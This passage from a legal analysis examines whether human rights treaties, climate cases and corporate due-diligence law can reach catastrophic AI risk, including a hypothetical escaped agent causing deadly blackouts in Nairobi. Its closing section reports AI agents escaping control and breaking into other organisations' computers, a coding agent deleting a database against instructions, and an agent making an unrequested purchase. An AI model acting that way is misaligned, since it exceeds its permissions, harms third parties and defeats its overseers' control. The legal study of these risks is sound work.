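In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), a second group of Dutch citizens instead challenged the government's legal position that the use of nuclear weapons could sometimes be lawful. They also told the UN Human Rights Committee that imminence had to mean something different for nuclear weapons than for any other subject. The Committee repeated the test from *E.W.* almost word for word and never responded to this point. It deserved a response, because if a disaster can go from unlikely to irreversible within hours, people who must wait until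 it is imminent will never have time to complain. The same would be true of an AI system that copied itself widely before anyone noticed.

The nearest parallel to AI development is *André Brun v. France* (2006), a UN Human Rights Committee case about an open-air trial of genetically modified maize. Like a frontier AI project, the trial was a private experiment with an unfamiliar technology, its critics feared distant and uncertain harm, and the government had the power to forbid it. France's agriculture minister authorised the company Biogemma to grow the crops in April 2000. The following year, Brun and about 200 other people destroyed a plot of them, and an appeal court later gave him a suspended prison sentence and a fine of 300 euros. Brun argued that nobody knew the crops' long-term risks, so the state should have applied the precautionary principle, and that he had acted out of necessity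 because it hadn't. The Committee found no actual violation and no imminent threat to him, and it did not rule on the precautionary principle.

Brun's conviction affected him personally, but it didn't make him a victim of the danger he had protested against. The UN Human Rights Committee had already reached a similar result in *E.C.W. v. The Netherlands* (1993), which concerned a doctor who sat down on the road to the Woensdrecht base. The Committee held that a conviction for obstructing traffic raised no issue about the right to life. In *A.R.U. v. Netherlands* (1993), it also rejected the complaint of a conscript who refused to serve in an army that planned for nuclear war. Being arrested for blocking the entrance to a data centre would probably not get activists' complaint about the danger of AI heard either.

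### How the climate cases got further

Ioane Teitiota comes from Kiribati, a Pacific country whose islands rise no more than three metres above the sea. New Zealand refused him asylum and deported him in September 2015. He argued that rising seas had spoiled the drinking water, destroyed crops and caused deadly disputes over land. New Zealand answered that his situation was no different from that of anyone else in Kiribati, which was true, and which would have been fatal under *E.W.*

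The UN Human Rights Committee nevertheless accepted him as a victim in its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020). It reasoned that in deportation cases the requirement of imminence applies mainly to the decision to remove someone. The danger in Kiribati was general, but New Zealand was about to send one particular man into it. This reasoning is of little use in a complaint about AI, because no government decides to expose one named person to an escaped system.

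Teitiota then lost on the merits. The Committee accepted that Kiribati was likely to become uninhabitable, but thought that 10 to 15 years left time for its government and other countries to protect people or move them. Two of the 18 members dissented. One of them, Duncan Laki Muhumuza, compared the deportation to "forcing a drowning person back into a sinking vessel". Shany, whose remark about the stable door had seemed helpful to an AI claim, took part in the decision and did not dissent.

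The next complaint came from people who were already losing land. Daniel Billy and seven other Torres Strait Islanders, who also acted for six children, live on four low-lying Australian islands. One of the islands, Masig, loses about a metre of shoreline a year, and a tidal surge there scattered human remains from family graves. Australia cited *E.W.* and argued that the islanders faced no current or imminent violation. The UN Human Rights Committee disagreed in its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2023), which it adopted in July 2022. It found that the islanders had personally experienced "real predicaments", that they were extremely vulnerable, and that the risk to their rights was "more than a theoretical possibility".

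The Committee found that Australia's delay in building sea walls and taking other measures to adapt to the rising sea had violated the islanders' right to private life, family and home, and their right as a minority to enjoy their culture. It did not find a violation of the right to life, because the islanders had not shown that their health had suffered or that they faced physical danger, and because it again thought that 10 to 15 years left time to act. Muhumuza and another member, Hernán Quezada Cabrera, would have found that the right to life was violated too. Carlos Gómez Martínez dissented because he would have found no violation at all. He couldn't see how the same sea walls could be good enough for the right to life but not for the other two rights.

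The European case went furthest. Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, complained together with four members aged over 80 that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change and that heatwaves were damaging their health. The Swiss authorities had turned them away, partly on the ground that climate change also affected people other than women over 75.

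According to the European Court of Human Rights' press release *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024), individuals can complain only if they are exposed to the effects of climate change with "high intensity" and have a pressing need for individual protection. The Court called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. It admitted the association's complaint instead, because the association's members did not have to qualify as victims themselves.

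The Court found, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, because it had never set a proper limit on its emissions and had missed its earlier targets. It also found, unanimously, that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court by not taking its case seriously. It chose not to examine the right to life. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* notes that the governments still overseeing the judgment have asked for another report in 2026.

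| Case | Who complained | Victim status or standing | Right to life | Other rights violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E.W.* (1993) | 6,588 Dutch citizens | No | No ruling | None |
| *Bordes and Temeharo* (1996) | Two residents of Tahiti | No | No ruling | None |
| *Aalbersberg* (2006) | 2,084 Dutch citizens | No | No ruling | None |
| *Brun* (2006) | A French protester | No | No ruling | None |
| *Teitiota* (2020) | A man whom New Zealand was deporting | Yes | No violation | None |
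| *Daniel Billy* (2022) | Eight islanders, also for six children | Yes | No violation | Home, private and family life; minority culture |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024) | Four women and an association | Association only | No ruling | Private and family life; access to a court |

None of these complaints led to a finding that a state had violated the right to life. People who argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI cite both *Teitiota* and *Daniel Billy*. The two cases support the broad duty in General Comment 36, but they give much weaker support to the idea that a distant threat puts a state in breach today, because in both the Committee treated the distance as a reason to find no violation.

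A lawyer could still try to use this reasoning to support a complaint about AI. The Committee relied on the time left for governments to step in, and a loss of control might leave no such time. It also observed in *Teitiota* that, where a whole country may disappear under the sea, living conditions could become incompatible with a life of dignity before that happens, so it doesn't always require the worst to have occurred. The lawyer would need evidence both that an AI disaster was coming and that the chance to prevent it was running out.

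### A training run before the Committee

Suppose a company in the Netherlands plans to train an AI model far more capable than any that exists now, and the government allows it. Five thousand residents complain to the Committee. They argue that the model could escape human control and kill them, and that the state has violated their right to life by letting the training go ahead.

Under *E.W.*, the number of people complaining is not a problem. It also does not matter that a private company will do the training, because the permission is an act of the state. If no law required permission, they could complain about that omission instead. They would normally have to go through the Dutch courts first.

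The residents would first struggle to show that the harm is imminent. The training has not hurt any of them, and it would do so only if the model turned out to be dangerous, got past the company's safeguards and then did something lethal. The government would cite respected researchers who consider this far-fetched, and in *Bordes* the Committee declined to settle a scientific controversy about a possible catastrophe. The residents also couldn't show a violation "specific to each of them", because each would run the same risk as their neighbours and people in other countries. The Committee would almost certainly declare the complaint inadmissible without considering whether the training was safe.

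A decision might also come too late for the residents. In *E.W.*, the Committee took almost two and a half years to decide the complaint, after several years in the Dutch courts. A company can finish a training run in months, so the model might already be out of date when the residents got their answer. The Committee can ask a state to hold off while it considers a complaint, but it refused to do so for the tests in the Pacific and again for Teitiota's deportation.

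They would do better with a narrower complaint. Suppose an agent built on the company's previous model had broken into the network of a hospital in Utrecht, and the government then let the company carry on without new safeguards. Patients who depended on that hospital could point to a danger to themselves, and the earlier break-in would be good evidence that the danger was more than theoretical. Their case would be about hospital security rather than human extinction. But if they won, the remedy might include stricter containment rules for the company, which would protect everyone else too.

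### An association in Strasbourg

Suppose the residents set up an association and take the case to the European Court of Human Rights. Any member who applied in her own name would probably fail, like the four Swiss women, because she couldn't show that AI put her in more danger than other people.

The association would easily meet some of the conditions. Sefkow-Werner points out in *Consistent Inconsistencies in the ECtHR’s Approach to Victim Status and Locus Standi* that the Court applied "mostly formal criteria" to the Swiss group. An association must be lawfully established in the country or entitled to act there, exist to defend the rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. A serious group with members and a suitable constitution could meet these requirements.

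Whether the association could use this test at all is much less certain. The Court made an exception for associations because climate change concerns all of humanity and because one generation shouldn't leave the next to carry most of the burden. The association would argue that the same reasons apply to AI, because it threatens everyone and no individual can challenge it alone. The government would answer that states had already recognised climate change as a common concern in the Paris Agreement, and that the Court was building on that decision. For now the government probably has the better argument. The Court took great care to exclude public-interest complaints, and it would be reluctant to let every group with a fear about the future bring complaints in the same way.

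Even if the Court extended the exception, the association would have to act for people who could arguably claim to face specific threats to their lives, health or well-being. The Swiss association acted for older members who suffered in heatwaves, whereas a group worried about extinction could point only to the entire population.

Its best chance might be the claim about access to a court. The Swiss association won that point unanimously, but the judges limited it to enforcing measures already in national law. If Dutch or EU law obliged the company to test its model for dangerous abilities, and the Dutch courts dismissed the association's lawsuit without looking at the evidence, it could complain about the dismissal. It would have to persuade the Court that the law in question gave its members rights and did not merely regulate the company. Success would establish that national judges had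 to take the case seriously, but it would not stop the training.

### Harm that someone has measured

The climate rulings rest on facts that hardly any of the parties disputed. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the judges took it "as a matter of fact" that climate change exists, that it seriously threatens people's rights, and that states know this and can do something about it. They could rely on the UN's climate science panel and the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement. The Swiss government did not deny the emergency. In its reply to the Committee in the Torres Strait case, the Australian Government (2023) acknowledged the "visible and tangible impacts" of the rising sea.

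The European Court has repeated that the right to private and family life covers sufficiently severe risks as well as harm that has already happened, provided there is evidence that the risk exceeds a certain threshold. An AI claim could satisfy that rule in theory, but in practice it would lack the evidence, because nobody has found a way to measure the danger. Scientists can estimate how much carbon the world may still emit before it passes a given temperature, and a court can then ask a government for its share of that amount. Regulators can count the computing power used in a training run, but they can't say how much would be too much.

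The link between a state's failure to act and a particular dangerous AI model might be much easier to prove than the link between Swiss emissions and a heatwave in Zurich. Greenhouse gases from every country mix in the atmosphere, so Switzerland could argue that its own contribution was too small to matter. The Court rejected this argument. The applicants had to show only that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome", not that the harm would never have happened if Switzerland had acted. A training run, by contrast, usually has one developer, and the host government can order changes or stop it.

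The AI claim therefore lacks agreement about the risk. The International AI Safety Report is the closest equivalent to the climate panel's assessments, and its second edition recorded no such agreement. If a later edition reported a consensus that the danger was serious, an association would have far more evidence to put before the judges, even if no one had yet been hurt.

### Routes that need no victim

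Several procedures don't depend on a victim, and some of them reach countries whose residents can't bring a complaint. The most regular is state reporting, which requires every party to the ICCPR to report periodically to the Human Rights Committee on how it is carrying out the treaty. Campaign groups can send in their own evidence before the Committee questions the state's officials in public and publishes recommendations. The United States must report even though it never joined the Optional Protocol. As the lawyer in *Bordes* noted, the Committee has used these sessions to ask about infant mortality, public health and the environment, which affect whole populations. It could also ask how a government would detect that an AI system had escaped.

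In the Universal Periodic Review, UN members examine one another's human rights records every few years at the Human Rights Council. Campaigners have used this review to raise a danger that everyone shares. In *The Netherland's nuclear weapons policies and human rights law*, a group of civil society organisations argued that the Netherlands violates the right to life by hosting about 20 American nuclear bombs and taking part in NATO's plans to use them. They relied on General Comment 36 and asked the government to support a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. They did not have to identify a Dutch person whom the bombs had harmed, so they avoided the obstacle that defeated 6,588 people in 1993.

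A similar submission about AI would be easy to write, and it could be about China or the United States as well as the Netherlands. But the reviewing states can only make recommendations, which the country under review can reject. A country can also skip its own review, as the United States did in November 2025.

One state can also accuse another of failing to meet its obligations under the Covenant, if both have accepted the procedure in article 41. Committee member Gentian Zyberi mentioned this procedure in a separate opinion in *Daniel Billy*. States have been very reluctant to use it because the accused government can easily retaliate.

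UN bodies sometimes take up a danger on their own initiative. While the complaint about the French tests was pending, members of the UN Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, an expert body, were considering a draft resolution on the same tests, *Nuclear tests and the enjoyment of human rights* (1995). They could express deep concern about the right to life without asking who the victims were. Türk did much the same for AI in September 2026.

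An advisory opinion carries more legal weight. The UN General Assembly can put a legal question to the International Court of Justice, as it did about nuclear weapons in the 1990s and more recently about climate change. It could ask what states must do to protect people from AI systems that nobody can control. The opinion would not bind anyone, but governments and national courts would find it hard to ignore. The request needs only a majority in the Assembly, where no country has a veto.

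An advisory opinion can hurt campaigners' later cases, as it did in *Aalbersberg*. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice did not declare the use of nuclear weapons illegal in all circumstances. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on that opinion five years later when it dismissed the campaigners' case.

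## Private developers and harm that crosses borders

Nearly everyone in those cases accused the government of the country where they lived. But a frontier AI accident at a private company in the United States or China could hurt people almost anywhere. A victim abroad would have to show that some government should have controlled the company, and also that this government owed a duty to a person outside its borders, which is usually harder to show.

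### Why the treaties don't bind companies

Only states can join the ICCPR, so OpenAI and DeepSeek cannot become parties. The Human Rights Committee wrote in General Comment 31 (2004) that the Covenant's obligations "do not, as such, have direct horizontal effect" in international law. This means that someone harmed by a company can't accuse the company of breaching the Covenant. But the Committee added that a state has not fully met its own obligations until it protects people from private parties as well.

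The right to life therefore reaches companies through domestic law. In September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, a milder bill than the one he vetoed in 2024. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The risks it covers include a model evading its developer's control and contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, whether or not they are Californians. A human rights lawyer could regard the law as partly fulfilling the duty to protect, whatever the legislators intended.

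In 2014 the Human Rights Council voted to start negotiating a treaty on business and human rights, with China and Kenya in favour and the United States against. The talks were still going on when Türk opened a UN business forum in November 2025, according to UN News' *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (2025). Even the drafts rely mostly on states, which would have to regulate companies and give victims access to their courts.

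National judges have occasionally gone further. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court let Eritrean workers continue a lawsuit against a Canadian mining company over alleged slavery and forced labour. The judges thought it arguable that unwritten international law binds companies directly. The parties settled before the question went to trial, and the argument works best for wrongs that every state already condemns, which don't include careless testing of an AI model.

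### The Guiding Principles

The main international standard for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in June 2011. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, wrote the 31 principles after six years of consultation. They give states a duty to protect human rights and companies a responsibility to respect them, and call for victims to have access to a remedy. Ruggie used "responsibility" because he was describing what society expects of companies. According to their introduction, the principles are not meant to create new legal obligations.

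To respect human rights, a company should avoid violating people's rights and deal with any harm it is involved in. This applies to every internationally recognised right, including the right to life, and to companies of every size. According to a Global Network Initiative report on a Geneva meeting, start-ups often have much less capacity to do this work, and depend on larger firms for their models and computing power.

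The principles set out the work, called human rights due diligence, in four steps:

1. Assess the actual and potential effects of the business on people's rights, using expert advice and consulting those who may suffer them.
2. Act on the findings, by giving someone in the company the authority and budget to prevent the harm.
3. Track whether the measures are working.
4. Tell the public, and especially the people at risk, what the company is doing.

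A frontier developer might test a model for dangerous abilities, stop the project if the safeguards prove too weak, monitor the model's behaviour and publish the results. It would then repeat these steps, since a new model or a new use can change the risks. Due diligence was also the central concept in the study that Türk's office published in June, as the University of Padova Human Rights Centre notes. The study calls for due diligence at every stage from design and training data to remedies, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*. It also identifies government purchasing as a major gap, because officials often buy AI from private companies under rules without strong human rights standards. A government that buys from a developer could require due diligence in the contract, without waiting for new legislation.

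Under the principles, a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (the limits on restoring those people to their earlier position). A data leak might be high in scope but low in scale. Human extinction would be as severe as possible on all three measures, since everyone would die and nobody could be compensated.

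Probability matters less under the principles than in ordinary risk management. In its 2012 guide to them, the UN human rights office wrote that for human rights "severity is the predominant factor", although probability may help a company decide what to tackle first. A developer therefore couldn't leave extinction out of its assessment just because it thought the chance was small. Under the principles, good works also do not offset a failure to respect rights, so an AI company can't use the diseases its models may cure to excuse deaths they may cause.

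A company ranks potential harms by severity only after deciding which ones belong on its list, so the ranking doesn't settle whether extinction by AI is possible. A company that thinks the danger is imaginary could leave it out in good faith. That excuse is much less convincing from developers whose leaders have said publicly that AI could be a risk to humanity. Those developers should at least assess the danger and explain what they are doing about it.

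The principles have no court or inspectorate to make companies do this. The companies' own promises have also proved easy to revise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had found that the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments. The institute gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+.

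### What European law requires

The UN's Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of experts that promotes the principles, told the Human Rights Council in 2025 that states were moving from voluntary guidelines on AI to binding laws. But it found those laws fragmented and full of broad exceptions, according to ReliefWeb.

The most ambitious attempt to turn the Guiding Principles into law is the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. It requires large companies to identify, prevent and end harm to human rights and the environment, and it uses the principles' three measures of severity. The rights it protects include the right to life. In its original form, it would eventually have covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above 450 million euros.

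EU lawmakers cut the directive back before it took effect. Under amendments agreed in December 2025 and adopted early in 2026, it covers EU companies only if they have more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above 1.5 billion euros, and foreign companies only if their turnover within the EU exceeds the same amount. Member states have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. Regulators will be able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The amendments also removed an EU-wide rule that would have let victims claim compensation, leaving that question to each country's law.

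As of December 2026, no AI developer has obligations under the directive yet. Google and Microsoft will almost certainly be covered, and the larger specialist AI companies may be too if their European sales are high enough. France has had a similar law since 2017, but its threshold of 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, is too high to cover Mistral, the leading French developer.

The directive seems to cover an AI model's escape from a test environment, because a company has to examine its own operations, which should include training and testing a model. After a sale, it mainly covers distribution, transport and storage. That scope makes sense for shoes or car parts, but it leaves out most of what customers do with a product, including using an AI model to help make a weapon.

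The EU's AI Act already does more about this danger. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 lists loss of control as a systemic risk. Complying with the Act wouldn't prove that a company had respected everyone's human rights, but the Act gives a regulator the power to ask for evidence.

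### The response to Türk's letter

On 7 September 2026 Türk said he would write to AI companies asking them to do whatever they could immediately to make their systems safer, Prothom Alo reported in *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. In his open letter of 14 September, he asked governments and developers to agree on rules for frontier models "grounded in international human rights law", according to The New Indian Express. He wanted the developers' host states to require incident reports, verify what models can do and make human rights due diligence mandatory. Global Issues reported that he also called self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", but welcomed an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposing outside evaluation and a slower pace.

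None of the leading developers appears to have published a reply to the letter. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had endorsed the proposal in Amodei's essay, but the essay came out two days before the letter. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it would be a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Eight days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked UN members to cooperate on safety standards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026).

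On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a joint declaration on AI safety and security with executives from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and other firms, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Neither the American nor the Chinese leader was among those signatories.

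These steps overlap with what Türk asked for, especially on outside evaluation. But PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts and former government evaluators thought the two companies were also trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own safety rules. A standards body that the companies design themselves is close to the self-regulation that Türk found insufficient.

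Companies sometimes answer questions about human rights. In May 2026 Amnesty International wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about military uses of their models. No rule obliged either company to reply. OpenAI (2026) replied within a week that democratic security and human rights are "deeply interconnected", and that AI could protect people if it had appropriate safeguards and meaningful human oversight. Anthropic had not replied by the time Amnesty published the exchange.

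### When a state owes a duty to people abroad

If victims can't bring claims against companies under the treaties, they have to bring them against the state that let the companies operate. Most human rights treaties protect people within a state's "jurisdiction". That normally means people on its territory, but courts have extended it to people its soldiers detain abroad and to places its army occupies. An AI accident wouldn't involve detention or occupation, so a claim by victims abroad would depend on whether jurisdiction also covers people whom a state harms from a distance or lets a company harm.

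The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave the most generous answer in Advisory Opinion OC-23/17, the 2017 opinion that also endorsed precaution. Colombia had asked about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean. The Court advised that people harmed by cross-border pollution are within the jurisdiction of the state where it started, if that state has effective control over the activities that caused the harm. The state doesn't need control over the victims. The Court reasoned that only the state of origin can stop the pollution at its source.

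Paragraph 63 of the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 36 extends the right to life to people abroad whom a state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". Paragraph 22 applies similar wording to companies based in a state's territory, so it is the better authority on private AI development. The Committee applied the test in paragraph 63 to the sinking of a boat in the Mediterranean in 2013, which killed more than 200 people. Malta was responsible for rescues in that area, but the passengers had called Italy for help and an Italian navy ship was nearby. In a decision published in 2021, the Committee found that the passengers had been within Italy's jurisdiction because Italy's choices affected them directly and foreseeably.

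The Committee has been more cautious about companies. In *Yassin v. Canada* (2017), Palestinian villagers complained about two firms registered in Canada that were building homes for Israeli settlers on the village's land in the West Bank. The Committee accepted that a state may have to stop its companies from violating rights abroad, but it dismissed the complaint because the villagers had not sufficiently shown the link between Canada's obligations, the firms' actions and the harm to them.

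*Sacchi v. Argentina* (2021) combines the two approaches. Sixteen children, including Greta Thunberg, filed a complaint about climate change with the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child against Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey, which had all accepted the Committee's complaints procedure. The Committee adopted the Inter-American Court's test of whether the state controls the source of the harm, and added that the harm must have been reasonably foreseeable. It held that the children were within the jurisdiction of the states they accused, even when they lived elsewhere. But it rejected the complaint because the children had not first gone to court in those five countries.

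The European Court of Human Rights rejected this approach in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), decided on the same day as the Swiss women's case. Six young people in Portugal had complained about Portugal and 32 other countries, arguing that each country's emissions affected them wherever they lived. The Court accepted jurisdiction only for Portugal, and dismissed the complaint against Portugal because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first. It feared that accepting jurisdiction for the other countries would make every member state answerable to people almost anywhere and turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty".

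That worry applies to AI to some extent, since an escaped system could also harm people anywhere. But only a few countries host frontier developers, whereas every country emits greenhouse gases, so a test based on control over the source would cover only a small number of states, each with real power to prevent the harm. The Inter-American approach arguably suits AI better than it suits climate change, although the Court wrote it for environmental damage and no human rights body has applied it to software.

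### The duty that states owe one another

International law has an older rule about cross-border harm that doesn't depend on human rights. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The United States took the matter to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible. Under this rule, states may not let people use their territory in a way that causes serious harm of this kind to another country.

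The International Court of Justice applied the modern version of this rule in its unanimous July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. States must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and the Court called the standard stringent because the threat is serious. A government can be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters, even though their emissions are not its own acts. The Court also said that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay prevention, which supports the narrower view that precaution is part of due diligence, at least for the environment.

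A lawyer would need a rule broader than the one on cross-border pollution to cover an AI system that disables a foreign power grid. The most likely source is the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Many governments think this applies to cyberattacks, but the United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough evidence of a general duty of due diligence in international law. The knowledge requirement is also a problem, because a government may learn that a model has escaped only after the damage begins.

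States owe this duty to other states. The climate opinion didn't create a way for individuals to complain, and it left each human rights treaty's own terms to determine how far that treaty reaches. A victim would need her government to take up the matter.

### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The two countries that matter most have joined different treaties, and their commitments have different gaps.

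| Treaty or procedure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| ICCPR | Joined in 1992 | Signed in 1998, not ratified |
| Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights | Signed in 1977, not ratified | Joined in 2001 |
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Signed in 1995, not ratified | Joined in 1992 |
| American Convention on Human Rights | Signed in 1977, not ratified | Not open to China |
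| Individual complaints to UN treaty bodies | None accepted | None accepted |
| Complaints by other states under the ICCPR | Accepted | Not accepted |
| General jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice | Withdrew in the 1980s | Not accepted |

Both have also joined the treaties against torture and racial discrimination, which have little to do with an AI accident.

The United States denies that the ICCPR gives it duties to people abroad. Article 2 covers people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and American officials read "and" to mean that a person must meet both conditions. Eleanor Roosevelt, then an American delegate, proposed the reference to territory in 1950 because her government did not want to guarantee rights in the countries it was occupying after the war. The Human Rights Committee and the International Court of Justice both reject the American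 reading.

Harold Koh, the State Department's senior lawyer, argued in a 2010 memo that the US government should partly abandon its position that its human rights duties apply only on American territory. He thought the duty to respect rights applies to American officials when they control people abroad, but the duty to ensure rights, which includes protecting people from private companies, was still generally limited to American territory. The government didn't adopt his view, the best-known dissent within it, and doing so would not have helped the foreign victims of an American AI company.

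China has signed but not ratified the ICCPR, so its only duty under that treaty is not to defeat its purpose. But China is bound by the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which covers health and food, two of the rights that Türk named. The committee that monitors this Covenant said in 2017 that states must prevent companies they can control from violating these rights abroad. The committee can question Chinese officials about this in its periodic reviews, but a person harmed by a Chinese model couldn't bring it a complaint.

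### A blackout in Kenya

Suppose an AI agent escapes while a company in San Francisco is testing it, and copies itself to rented servers in Ireland, Brazil and Singapore. From there it breaks into the network of a Kenyan electricity company. The power fails in Nairobi, a hospital's backup generator doesn't start, and 30 patients on ventilators die. The American government knew about earlier escapes but had required no new safeguards.

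The company caused the harm, so under the Guiding Principles it should help to provide a remedy, but the families can't enforce that. Kenya clearly owed the patients protection, since they died on its territory, and the families could ask the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to examine whether it had neglected the grid. But Kenya had no power to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco. The Institute for Human Rights and Business says in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the people most exposed to harm from AI have the least capacity to govern it.

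The tests for duties abroad give these results for the other four states:

| Test | United States | Ireland | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the source (OC-23/17) | Probably met, but not a party to the American Convention | Not a party | Arguable if it ignored a warning | Not a party |
| Impact on the right to life (General Comment 36) | Probably met, but the US rejects the test and accepts no individual complaints | Arguable if it ignored a warning | Arguable if it ignored a warning | Not a party to the ICCPR |
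| Control plus foreseeability, for child victims (*Sacchi*) | Not a party | Arguable if it ignored a warning | Arguable if it ignored a warning | Party, but accepts no individual complaints |
| European Convention (*Duarte Agostinho*) | Not a party | Not met | Not a party | Not a party |
| Duty between states to prevent harm | Arguable, but only for another state to raise | Same, if it knew | Same, if it knew | Same, if it knew |

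The American government bears the most responsibility, because it could have required containment rules or inspected the laboratory. Its lawyers might object that nobody controlled the agent once it had escaped, but control over the source of the harm should mean control over the testing that released the agent. They might also call the harm indirect, because the agent chose its own target. They would find it harder to deny that the harm was foreseeable, since companies had already reported agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

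The families still have almost no forum for this argument. They could petition the Inter-American Commission, which applies an older declaration to the United States and might borrow the reasoning of OC-23/17, but the United States could ignore its recommendations. Another state could use the ICCPR's procedure for complaints between governments, which the United States has accepted but no state has ever used. Kenya would have to accept the procedure before using it. Kenya also could not take the United States to the International Court of Justice without American consent or a treaty that provided for it.

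The states that accept complaints did much less wrong. Ireland and Brazil only had data centres where the agent rented space. If Irish officials learned what was happening and left the servers running for two days, the families might have a case before the Human Rights Committee, after trying the Irish courts. If nobody warned Ireland, it's hard to see what it should have done. The agent might also have switched to a server in Singapore, which has not accepted most of these procedures.

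An ordinary lawsuit looks more promising. Unlike the international treaties, Kenya's 2010 constitution binds companies, because its Bill of Rights "binds all State organs and all persons", including companies. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi ruled that it could hear a case against Meta, the American owner of Facebook, over claims that Facebook's algorithms had promoted posts that led to killings in Ethiopia. The families could rely on that ruling, though they might have to ask an American court to enforce any award. They could also sue for negligence in California, where the company would probably argue that Kenya was the better place for a trial. The Californian judge would have to decide only whether the company had been careless and whether that had caused the patients' deaths, not whether the United States owed the patients anything.

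## AI systems that escape human control

The Nairobi lawsuit would at least start from the deaths of thirty people. The agents that escaped in 2026 broke into computers, apparently without injuring anybody. Human rights law can describe what an escaped system does to its victims, but it is less clear whether it can describe the escape itself. Part of the difficulty is that even specialists in AI risk disagree about what "loss of control" means.

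### Degrees of lost control

The two most influential definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report limits the term to cases where systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". An agent that ignores one instruction could meet the first definition but falls far short of the second.

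Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to define loss of control by examining what writers on the subject meant by it. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate the damage. They then rated each scenario on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used these ratings to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

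| Degree | What it covers | Concrete scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that is easy to contain | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | 4 |

The line between the first two degrees is about $1.4 billion in economic losses. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Every concrete scenario in the literature fell above the line, so they don't count a Deviation, the first degree, as a loss of control.

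A dollar threshold suits officials planning for national emergencies, but it fits human rights law badly because a single arbitrary killing can violate the right to life, as the Human Rights Committee found in Guerrero's case. American regulators value a life at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, the deaths in Nairobi would come to about $400 million, far below the threshold, even though the agent that caused them was hard to contain.

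Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both scales because the scenarios rarely contained enough detail to measure persistence separately. They acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure. Using one estimate leaves no obvious place in the scheme for an agent that nobody can switch off but that has so far done little damage. A human rights lawyer would also have the least to work with in that case.

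The smaller failures are well documented. One coding agent deleted a company's entire database after being told to change nothing. OpenAI trained Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to ask before buying anything, but it made a purchase for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues class both failures as Deviations. The break-ins of 2026 were more serious because the agents entered the systems of organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. Judged by cost alone, they would probably still be Deviations.

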